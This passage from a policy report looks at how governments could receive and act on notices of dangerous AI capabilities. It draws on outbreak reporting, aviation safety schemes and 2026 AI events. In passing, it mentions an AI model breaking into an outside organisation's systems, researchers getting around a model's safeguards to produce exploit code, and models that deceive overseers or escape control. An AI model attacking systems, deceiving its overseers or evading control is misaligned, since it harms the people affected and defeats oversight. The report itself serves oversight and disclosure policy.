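The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2013 showed how governments can react when they know another country is infected. Nearly a quarter of the WHO's members imposed travel bans or other measures that the WHO had not called for, according to the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), an independent group that reviewed the response. The panel said these measures broke the regulations and caused political, economic and social harm. A study cited in *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a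 health emergency* put the share of governments that violated the WHO's travel recommendations at over 30%.

The Ebola epidemic is weaker evidence that countries hide outbreaks. A review committee reporting to the WHO in 2016 found that weak health systems had helped the virus spread undetected in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The Ebola panel blamed the WHO for "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring an emergency, and faster notices would not have fixed those delays.

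The review committee also found that many national focal points, the offices in each country that exchange information with the WHO, lacked the authority, training and resources to do their job. Health ministries or their equivalents hosted 83% of these offices. An official who needs permission from more powerful ministries may not be able to send a notice in time, even if everyone in the health ministry wants to send it. A safety team at an AI company could have the same difficulty if executives must approve its reports.

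*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* concludes that local delays in reporting the existence and extent of the COVID-19 outbreak set back the global response by several weeks. It also says these delays let the outbreak become a pandemic, but that is harder to establish because a virus that spreads so easily might have escaped containment even with prompt reporting.

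Governments again restricted travel against the WHO's advice. *The need for a coordinated international pandemic response* (Eaton and Humphreys, 2020) includes an interview with Seif Al-Abri, a senior health official in Oman. On February 3, 2020, Al-Abri told a government committee that the WHO did not recommend travel restrictions. Half an hour after leaving the meeting, he learned that Oman would suspend flights to and from China. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

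Oman's decision may have been sensible for Oman, since a travel ban can delay a virus's arrival even if it punishes the country that gave the warning. That makes it hard for governments to promise credibly that an honest notice won't lead to restrictions.

#### Vaccines for countries that reported meningitis

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tested whether incentives change what countries report. It used meningitis reports from 54 African countries and two events that changed the consequences of reporting.

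In 1987 meningitis broke out during the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia began requiring vaccination the next year, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries where the disease was common. Many pilgrims could not afford the $55 vaccine, so a government that reported an outbreak risked making the journey harder for its citizens. In 1996, after a large outbreak in Africa, the WHO helped set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccines to countries whose case reports crossed an epidemic threshold.

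The researchers estimated that after the Saudi requirement, an extra 5% of countries stopped reporting any cases each year, or about three of the 54. After the vaccine scheme began, about 6% more countries reported cases each year. Measles reports from the same countries showed no similar pattern, which suggests that a general change in health systems didn't cause these shifts.

The fall was largest among countries outside the "meningitis belt", the region with the most frequent outbreaks. A country with only occasional small outbreaks could plausibly claim to have none, unlike a country with a history of large ones. Similarly, a less prominent AI developer might be able to deny that its models had dangerous abilities without being questioned, which would be hard for the market leader.

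The study can't prove that incentives caused the changes, as the researchers acknowledge. The WHO introduced standard meningitis reporting when the vaccine scheme began, which may explain some of the increase. But standard reporting should have increased reports most inside the meningitis belt, and the rise was larger outside it. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the estimated effect of the Saudi requirement shrank to 3.4% and became less certain, while the effect of the vaccine scheme persisted. The evidence that rewards increase reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that penalties reduce it.

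For AI, a comparable reward might be free security help or expert testing for any developer that notifies the government. The Ebola panel suggested another reward, insurance to offset a country's economic losses after it reported an outbreak. Rewards can also encourage bargaining. Laxminarayan and colleagues note that Indonesia sought access to vaccines in return for sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu.

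#### The amendments of 2025

Amendments to the regulations took effect on September 19, 2025, according to the WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", its new highest alert level, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). Each country must also designate a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules, which could help focal points that other ministries ignore. Provisions on financing and access to medical products might make reporting more rewarding, if wealthy countries pay for them.

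Countries must still notify the WHO within 24 hours, and they still face no penalties if they don't. In 2021 an international panel proposed letting the WHO investigate possible outbreaks without the country's approval, but the amendments didn't include this. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* quotes one expert who doubted that inspections would achieve much without sanctions. Another, Lawrence Gostin, said that the panel's report gave the WHO "no real power to enforce state compliance". The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments and so aren't bound by them, according to South Centre (2025).

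### Aviation's bargain with pilots

Aviation regulators have done the most to make honest reports safe for the people who make them. In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

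The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over in 1976. It runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf, removes identifying details from reports, and warns the industry about hazards.

Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for it. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another violation in the previous five years doesn't qualify. The scheme has persuaded people to file more than two million reports, but nobody can say how much of the improvement in aviation safety is due to it, because aircraft, training and air traffic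 control improved too.

The American scheme is voluntary, but people who are required to report can also be given immunity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of an EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and promotes a "just culture", in which regulators don't punish people for honest mistakes but can still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. The paper recommends something similar for serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.

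#### Can immunity protect the negligent?

If the law bars regulators from using a company's report against it, a careless company could report just to protect itself. Suppose a developer ignores warnings for months, learns that a newspaper is about to publish the story, and sends a report the day before. Regulators may then have to prove from other sources what the company has just admitted.

The FAA's exceptions limit this danger. The protection in Moran's bill is much wider and has no such exceptions for careless or deliberate conduct. Regulators could still act on facts they found independently, but the company holds almost all of the evidence about an unreleased model.

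A narrower safe harbour, which would protect companies from certain penalties if they met its conditions, would be better. It could protect a developer from fines for an honest mistake that it reported promptly and without leaving out important facts, unless it had ignored warnings or repeated the same failure. People injured in the incident should still be able to sue. This narrower protection would probably produce somewhat fewer reports than full immunity, because companies would find it less attractive, but it would still give them a reason to prevent accidents as well as disclose them.

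#### Pilots and AI companies

Aviation's reporting scheme relies on anonymity, which is hard to provide for the few rival companies that train the most capable AI models. A pilot who reports a wrong turn is one of hundreds of thousands, so removing the pilot's name and airline usually hides who sent the report. AI companies are few and their incidents are distinctive. In July 2026, a category such as "model broke into an outside organisation's systems" would have pointed to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta.

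*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with categories, each broad enough to contain a sufficient number of reports. With so few developers, the categories would have to be very broad, and they would leave out most of the technical details that Arnold and Llerena want.

Pilots and AI companies also have different things to lose by reporting. The FAA can remove a pilot's main fear by promising not to suspend a licence. An AI company may worry more about investors, customers and rivals, and no regulator can promise how they will react. Airlines share an interest in safety, since a crash can make passengers nervous about flying in general. AI companies share some interests of this kind, but a dangerous new ability may also be a commercial advantage that a company wants to keep secret.

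Bommasani and colleagues observe that reporting systems may work better for risks that everyone wants to reduce. They cite evidence that compliance is low even when reporting bad reactions to vaccines is mandatory, and they propose safe harbours or other incentives where interests differ. This suggests that an aviation-style scheme for AI should start with attempted thefts of model weights and with tricks that defeat the safeguards of several companies' models, because each developer would learn something useful from its rivals' reports. Threshold notices are less promising, because the sender would reveal its progress and might get little in return.

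### Clear triggers and regular reports

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms and expanding it as officials learn. Reporting systems in other fields have sometimes had such broad criteria that the important reports got lost among the rest. The Hugging Face incident, which California officials said fell outside their law, shows the risk of starting too narrowly.

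Clear wording makes the penalty more credible, whether the trigger is narrow or broad. Suppose the chance of discovery is 20%, but a vague rule gives the company a 50% chance of persuading a court that it had no duty to report. The chance of paying the fine is then 10%, so the fine needed to outweigh a $50 million saving doubles from $250 million to $500 million.

Even with narrow triggers, regulators could be flooded with false reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could send them to distract regulators from real incidents, and that AI agents are getting better at writing convincing ones. Accepting reports only from registered developers would avoid most of this problem, but it would exclude victims and members of the public.

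Another option is to have every developer report on a fixed schedule, so that sending a report carries little stigma. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument by METR and other evaluators that regular reports save time and remove the incentive to rush assessments before a launch. Regular reports would also let companies anonymise and combine some findings, so that a company doesn't suffer for having looked harder than its rivals. The main disadvantage is delay. With quarterly reports, a finding that arises at a random time waits about six weeks on average, so the most dangerous findings still need an urgent notice.

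The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention show how a fixed schedule can fail. Since 1987, members have been supposed to declare high-containment laboratories, unusual outbreaks and other relevant activities. The treaty has no inspectors, and a country that sends nothing faces no penalty. For most of that time, fewer than half of the members took part in a typical year, and the share has only recently risen somewhat above half. *Beyond Predictable Paths* links under-reporting in this field to fears of exposing intellectual property, which AI companies share.

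Some declarations were also false. The Soviet Union submitted declarations while running a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. A missing declaration is easier to notice, so an AI regulator could require a signed statement every quarter, even from developers with nothing to report, and fine any company that missed the deadline. An executive who wanted to hide a finding would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than saying nothing. The statement should also list the tests the company ran, because otherwise an executive who had avoided looking for dangerous capabilities could sign it honestly.

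## What can a government do with a notice once it has one?

A government can, in rising order of force, question the developer, test the model, warn the people who would have to defend against it, coordinate its own agencies, and limit the model's release or use. No American body can do all of these well. The Commerce Department's testing office has skilled staff but can't give a developer orders. The department forced two Anthropic models offline under export law in June 2026, and its testers seem to have had little say. The European Commission has the clearest legal powers, but it has been able to fine developers only since August.

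### Asking questions and testing the model

A short notice might show only that a model did well on a worrying test. Before acting on it, an official would want to know how often the model succeeded, how much help it had, who can use it and whether the developer has stopped any work. Asking these questions takes little effort, and the answers might reveal a false alarm.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and fine a company that refuses. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or recall the model in the European market. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, but their work also covered research funding and industrial policy.

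U.S. government testers need the developer's consent to test a model. The main ones work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the office's new name, gives its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and studying risks such as hacking and biological weapons. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These allow developers to hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then see what a model could do for someone who got around its refusals.

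Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as an office with some of Washington's strongest technical staff and about $15 million to spend this year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Neither has regulatory powers, but AISI works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

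CAISI has also had trouble making its findings public. Administration officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to the White House about those reports. The restriction doesn't seem to cover every model, since NIST's page lists a later assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

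California's Office of Emergency Services can do less with a notice. It is mainly a disaster agency, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model. It can pass a report to the attorney general, who can subpoena documents, as he did after the Hugging Face attack.

The table compares the five receivers as of December 2026.

| Receiver | Questions | Tests | Warnings to defenders | Limits on release or use |
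|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Through other agencies | None |
| Commerce Department (US) | No AI reporting rule since January 2025 | Through CAISI | Through CAISI and other agencies | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | No special power under SB 53 | None | Can share reports with state and federal agencies | None |
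| AI Office (EU) | Binding | Binding | Can work with national authorities | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | With the National Cyber Security Centre | None |

### From finder to defender

A tested and confirmed danger is still useful only to people who can do something about it. The clearinghouse proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is meant to get the warning to them. Three of the paper's authors also wrote a shorter version for Congress. Combining the two, the process would work like this:

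1. A finder discovers a dangerous ability. The finder may be the developer, a government tester, a contractor or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator in government, through a compulsory or voluntary channel.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports by seriousness, ideally using a standard format so that staff can compare reports from different companies.
4. The coordinator sends the serious ones to a working group for that type of risk. One agency leads each group. The Energy Department, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons.
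5. The working group checks whether the threat is real and plans a response.
6. Defenders carry out the plan. The developer might restrict access to the model, while software makers and utilities fix their weak points. If hundreds or thousands of lives are at risk, the president and the National Security Council coordinate the response.

The shorter version, by Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, puts the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control arm. It budgets $8 million a year and 15 staff for between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the top of that range, each employee would have about

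1,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 67 reports a year,

or more than one a week. That is enough time to read a report, ask a few questions and forward it, but not to test a model. Testing would stay with CAISI and the working groups, and they would need more money too.

The fourth step is probably the most useful part of the design, because it assigns responsibility before a report arrives. Without it, a coordinator that received a report about a model that deceives its overseers, for example, might spend the first week looking for an agency willing to handle it.

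Kolt and colleagues propose a reporting scheme that focuses less on emergencies than on who should receive which information. Governments would receive everything, including plans for future training. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards, and a developer would get its rivals' information only if it contributed its own.

This gives companies a reason to take part, but a weaker one for the leading company, which usually has the most to reveal and the least to learn. Safety information is also hard to separate from trade secrets. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is both a safeguard and a way to build a better product.

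### Gold Eagle

The federal government has since built a clearinghouse for one type of risk, software flaws. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun collecting and ranking flaws.

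Gold Eagle accepts reports of flaws that AI models have found, checks them and removes duplicates, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. It then discloses the flaws through an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Removing duplicates matters because several companies' models may scan the same code and find the same flaws.

Gold Eagle covers the later steps of the O'Brien design, but only for hacking, because it deals with flaws in software. A developer would know where to report a flaw in a particular browser. But if the developer found that its new model could break into most browsers, a list of individual flaws would not convey the danger. Gold Eagle also has no evident role for a model that could help make a pathogen.

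The programme's terms are also unclear. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the announcement did not settle which companies would take part, how long findings would stay private, or whether software makers and infrastructure operators would commit to fixing what the programme found. A prompt warning may not protect a rural hospital that can't update an old machine.

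Companies that share flaws rely largely on a 2015 law for legal protection. Among other things, it limits their liability and exempts what they share from public records requests (Inside Privacy). The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, and the House approved an extension only to December 11 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). A company lawyer could reasonably hesitate to build a reporting process on protections that keep nearly expiring.

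#### Reviews before release

Under the June order's voluntary reviews of new models, the NSA's director uses a secret benchmark to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using its section on these reviews to create a mandatory licence.

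Thirty days should be long enough for many hacking tests, since Astra's longest browser attack took 41 hours. But outsiders can't tell what officials do when a test goes badly. In a September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the White House to publish the review framework, which was still confidential.

Coordination remains complicated because the order divided responsibility among several security agencies instead of putting CAISI at the centre. In October the president announced another body, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A task force can get agencies to talk to each other, but it would need a law to gain new powers over developers.

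### What two months' warning achieved

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what an early warning can do. In April 2026 Anthropic decided the model was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies access so they could look for weaknesses in their own systems. It later added about 150 more organisations, though no law required it to tell any of the participants.

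Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of similar ability with strong safeguards, on June 9. Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could use anything comparable. They arguably had longer, because Fable's safeguards were supposed to block dangerous hacking. Attackers would still have had to get around them or find another model.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls the early access an "ad hoc success" that gave defenders time to find and protect exposed systems. The number of attacks this prevented is harder to estimate. The research group Epoch AI found in June that Mythos was a real advance at exploiting flaws but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear, so defenders might have found some of the same flaws with older models.

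The government was slower than the companies to make use of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies, starting in late April. That work helped shape the June order, but the White House did not announce Gold Eagle until July 14, five weeks after Fable's release. The companies could start checking their software as soon as they had the model, while officials first had to design a system for receiving the companies' findings.

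### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

The Commerce Department stopped relying on cooperation on June 12, three days after Fable's release, when Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version with fewer safeguards for trusted users. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

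Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and objects that it gave no specific details of the danger. The company couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly, so it cut off access for everyone.

The warning that prompted the order came from another company, Amazon. Its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In the O'Brien design, a coordinator would have received this report and asked a working group to check it. Instead, senior officials heard the concern informally and went almost straight to the most forceful response available.

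Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials had some reason for alarm, since the company had decided that the model was too dangerous to release widely without safeguards. But checking whether older models could do the same is a basic step, and CAISI could presumably have done it quickly. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the order, with little effect on the decision. It attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

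#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

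Mayer Brown's lawyers call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. They point out that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticises private, one-off directives because they leave other companies and the public guessing about the threat.

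#### How it ended

On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. According to Fortune (2026), it lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security problems. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

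Anthropic also made new promises to tell the government about significant ways around its safeguards, share new safeguards for testing and give officials earlier access to important models. The order may therefore have done more to secure future notices from Anthropic than any existing American reporting law has.

The department's power seems to have influenced OpenAI as well. On June 26, two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's product, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

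Export controls are still a poor tool for dangerous models. They can't easily stop American employees from using a model inside the company, where it may first do harm, as the Hugging Face attack showed. They also interfere with cooperation between governments. As written, the June order would have barred the staff of Britain's AISI, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

### Why a biological warning may buy less

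Two months helped against hacking partly because software defenders can use the same tool as attackers. When a model finds a flaw, the software maker knows what to fix and can send the fix to millions of computers. A vaccine maker who learns from a notice that a model could help design a dangerous virus still doesn't know which virus to prepare for.

Biological defences also take longer to build. In 2020 Britain authorised the first fully tested coronavirus vaccine almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was exceptionally fast, and the developers knew which virus they were fighting.

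Attackers need time too. SecureBio stresses that biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work, while a model can attack a computer directly. Let H be the head start that a notice provides, A the time an attacker needs after getting the model, and D the time defenders need. The defence is ready in time if

H + A ≥ D.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose defenders have a two-month head start. That is ample time for a software fix that takes one month, even if attackers can strike at once. If an attacker needs six months to make a pathogen, defenders have eight months in total. A vaccine that takes 12 months would be four months late, but stricter screening of DNA orders that takes five months to introduce would be ready with three months to spare.

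Early notices about biological capabilities are therefore most useful for defences that work against many pathogens, such as screening DNA orders and restricting who can use the model. Governments could put these defences in place without waiting for a notice.

A notice about biological capability may also come later and be less certain than one about hacking. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually, with no clear threshold. Laboratory uplift studies can take much longer than hacking tests, so a 30-day review might end before the most informative results arrive.

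Officials also have fewer ways to pass on a biological warning. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) notes that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about biological risks from AI. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, proposes a permanent centre where officials and company staff with security clearances could study such threats together.

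### The power to suspend a model

Two proposals would give the government a power designed for AI, so that it would not have to improvise as it did in June. The FRONTIER Act, which would also create the federal incident reports described earlier, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover training, release or use inside the company. It would last 45 days at first and then up to 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger passed.

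A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million a day. Over the first 45 days, that comes to

45 × $10 million = $450 million,

and executives who defied it deliberately could face criminal charges.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is narrower. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

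One argument for letting the Secretary act first is that a model that had escaped its developer's control might do great damage in the days it took to argue a case. Another is that the government's evidence would often be incomplete because the developer held most of it. The argument for going to court first is that officials make mistakes and have political motives. The same Secretary's department took Fable from a huge number of users over a finding that may have shown nothing unusual, and a judge would at least have asked for the evidence.

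American courts can issue emergency orders within a day or so, which weakens the case against requiring court approval. But few judges can assess a technical claim about a model that quickly, so a court might trust the government or the company. A sensible compromise would be to let the Secretary suspend a model for a few days, with the order lapsing unless a court extended it. CAISI could supply the technical evidence.

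Both proposals would also restrain the government. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. The June order would probably have failed the act's test, since the few software flaws in Amazon's report fell far short of an imminent catastrophe. The department might still argue that the act would not cover an export order aimed at foreign intelligence services.

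The word "imminent" is a problem for threshold notices because they often arrive before anyone has tried to misuse the model. OpenAI's August warning about Astra would hardly have justified a suspension under either proposal. These powers are much better suited to an incident in progress, so for most threshold notices the government would still depend on testing, warnings and persuasion.

### A report with no reply

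None of the American reporting laws requires the recipient of a report to act on the danger it describes. California's emergency office could just read a notice, file it and include it in the next annual summary. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could ignore the alert. The bill also provides no money for the new office that would receive reports. President Trump's June order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital harmed because officials failed to act on a warning could not sue under it.

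Legislators could require whoever receives a notice to decide how to respond. The receiver might have five working days to record whether it will close the case, ask for more information, test the model, warn someone or seek a restriction, and to send the developer its answer. An inspector general could later check the records. Legislators have good reasons not to require intervention, since if most early notices are false alarms, requiring officials to restrict every reported model would do a lot of damage.

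This would have helped with EcoHealth's worrying mouse experiment, which sat in an annual report while officials renewed the funding, because someone at NIH would have had to write down why the result did not matter. Representative Moran's bill includes part of this idea. It would make the Commerce Department brief congressional leaders, who could then ask what the department had done.

### Who may see the reports?

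Sharing a report helps defenders, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Governments restrict sharing in several ways, some of which also keep warnings from people who need them.

Official secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to using a notice. Federal officials can't give secret intelligence to state employees or company engineers who lack clearances, and many engineers at AI companies are not US citizens. California may send its reports to federal agencies, but if the NSA secretly concluded that a model was dangerous, California's emergency office might never hear about it. Hersman suggests preparing versions of secret reports without the most sensitive parts and giving one-time briefings to people who need more.

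Other laws can discourage companies from sharing at all. Hersman explains that export rules cover some technical information about weapons, so a company that sends a biological finding to the wrong person could face civil or criminal penalties. Staying silent may be safer. Rival developers that exchange findings may also worry about antitrust law. Companies need written assurance in advance that a report to a named office, in a specified form, is legal.

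The American CAISI and the British AISI have agreed to share research and testing, but Hersman thinks a fully joint centre would take too long to negotiate and prefers a network of national bodies. Most other governments know far less about these models than the American and British governments do, and export controls could widen the gap.

#### A tempting target

A collection of good notices would be valuable to a spy or criminal because it could show which models have dangerous abilities, which safeguards have failed and which important software still has security flaws. From January 2027, a developer with one serious incident might have to send reports to California, New York, two Illinois agencies and the EU, creating five sets of files, each with a different level of security.

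The short reports that these laws allow are safer to hold because they contain less to steal. A receiver could ask for only a brief notice and examine the technical details on the developer's own systems or at one secure site. Working attack code should rarely leave that site, except to go to whoever must fix the flaw.

A government may also have its own uses for what it receives. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks. The NSA also helps run Gold Eagle and decides which models qualify for federal review. Its hackers could use an unfixed flaw in foreign software, so a company might fear that reporting the flaw would delay the repair. The United States has an interagency process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret. Congress could go further and require officials to report every flaw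 that reaches Gold Eagle to the software's maker within a fixed number of days.

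## How can a government discover a notice that was never sent?

Governments have mostly learned about missing reports by luck. A campaign group uncovered Texas A&M's unreported infection, a code enforcement officer found the laboratory in Reedley, and a customer discovered that Dugway was shipping live anthrax. NIH learned from a report almost two years late that one of EcoHealth's hybrid viruses had made mice sicker. Hugging Face told the public about the break-in five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

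A missing threshold notice is less likely to be discovered by chance than an unreported lab infection or hack. An infected researcher falls ill and a hacked company sees strange activity on its servers, but when a model passes a test for dangerous capabilities inside its developer's offices, there is no victim to complain. To find out that a notice is missing, someone has to read the company's records, test the model or talk to its staff. The European Commission can legally demand those records. In the United States, outsiders can mostly see them only with the company's permission.

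### Inspectors and document requests

Inspectors from the select agent programme can visit a laboratory unannounced and check its freezers against its inventory. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the programme does this work in-house and that its inspectors mostly know enough to do it, although one former official thought they often struggled to keep up with the newest research. A government would probably find it harder to hire AI inspectors, because AI companies want the same people.

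An inspector at an AI company would look for test results, alerts from monitoring software and messages in which staff discuss a worrying finding. One round of tests can produce thousands of transcripts, too many to read in full. It would be quicker to take the list of tests in the company's safety framework, ask for each result, and find out why the company had cancelled or repeated any test. Anderson-Samways and Acharya warn that organisations might prepare for a fixed checklist by covering up their faults. They suggest keeping the checklist secret, changing it often and making many visits unannounced.

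None of the American AI laws gives inspectors a right to enter a developer's offices. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission relies mainly on requests for documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model and can ask for its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model they suspect is dangerous, so an inquiry can begin without a notice from the developer.

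Officials still have to know what to ask for, and they can't ask about a model by name if nobody outside the company has heard of it. The Commission could instead ask for the results of every dangerous-capability test the company has run since a certain date. A company with something to hide would then have to reveal it, refuse or give a false answer, and the Act allows fines for the last two. The power to fine is still new, so there is little evidence yet of how companies will respond.

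### Auditors whom companies hire

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state requires this yet. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

An annual audit comes too late to warn defenders. If a model can cross a threshold at any time of year, the auditor arrives six months later on average and then has to write a report. The main benefit is deterrence, because an executive who expects an auditor to read the test records has less to gain by hiding a result. The auditor also needs the right instructions, because one who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework would find nothing wrong if the framework included no commitment to notify anyone.

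Six companies have promised to hire auditors without waiting for a law. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

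The accord at first contained no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed with the president's AI task force that each would form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31. They face no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They may therefore have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

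A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this matters. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Economists including Esther Duflo arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor who received a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

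The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Still, a government could copy all the changes by charging AI companies a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The FRONTIER Act would take the milder step of having GAO report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo says that checking only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to do this work itself, but one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still unreleased,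 which supports its case.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks.

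Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

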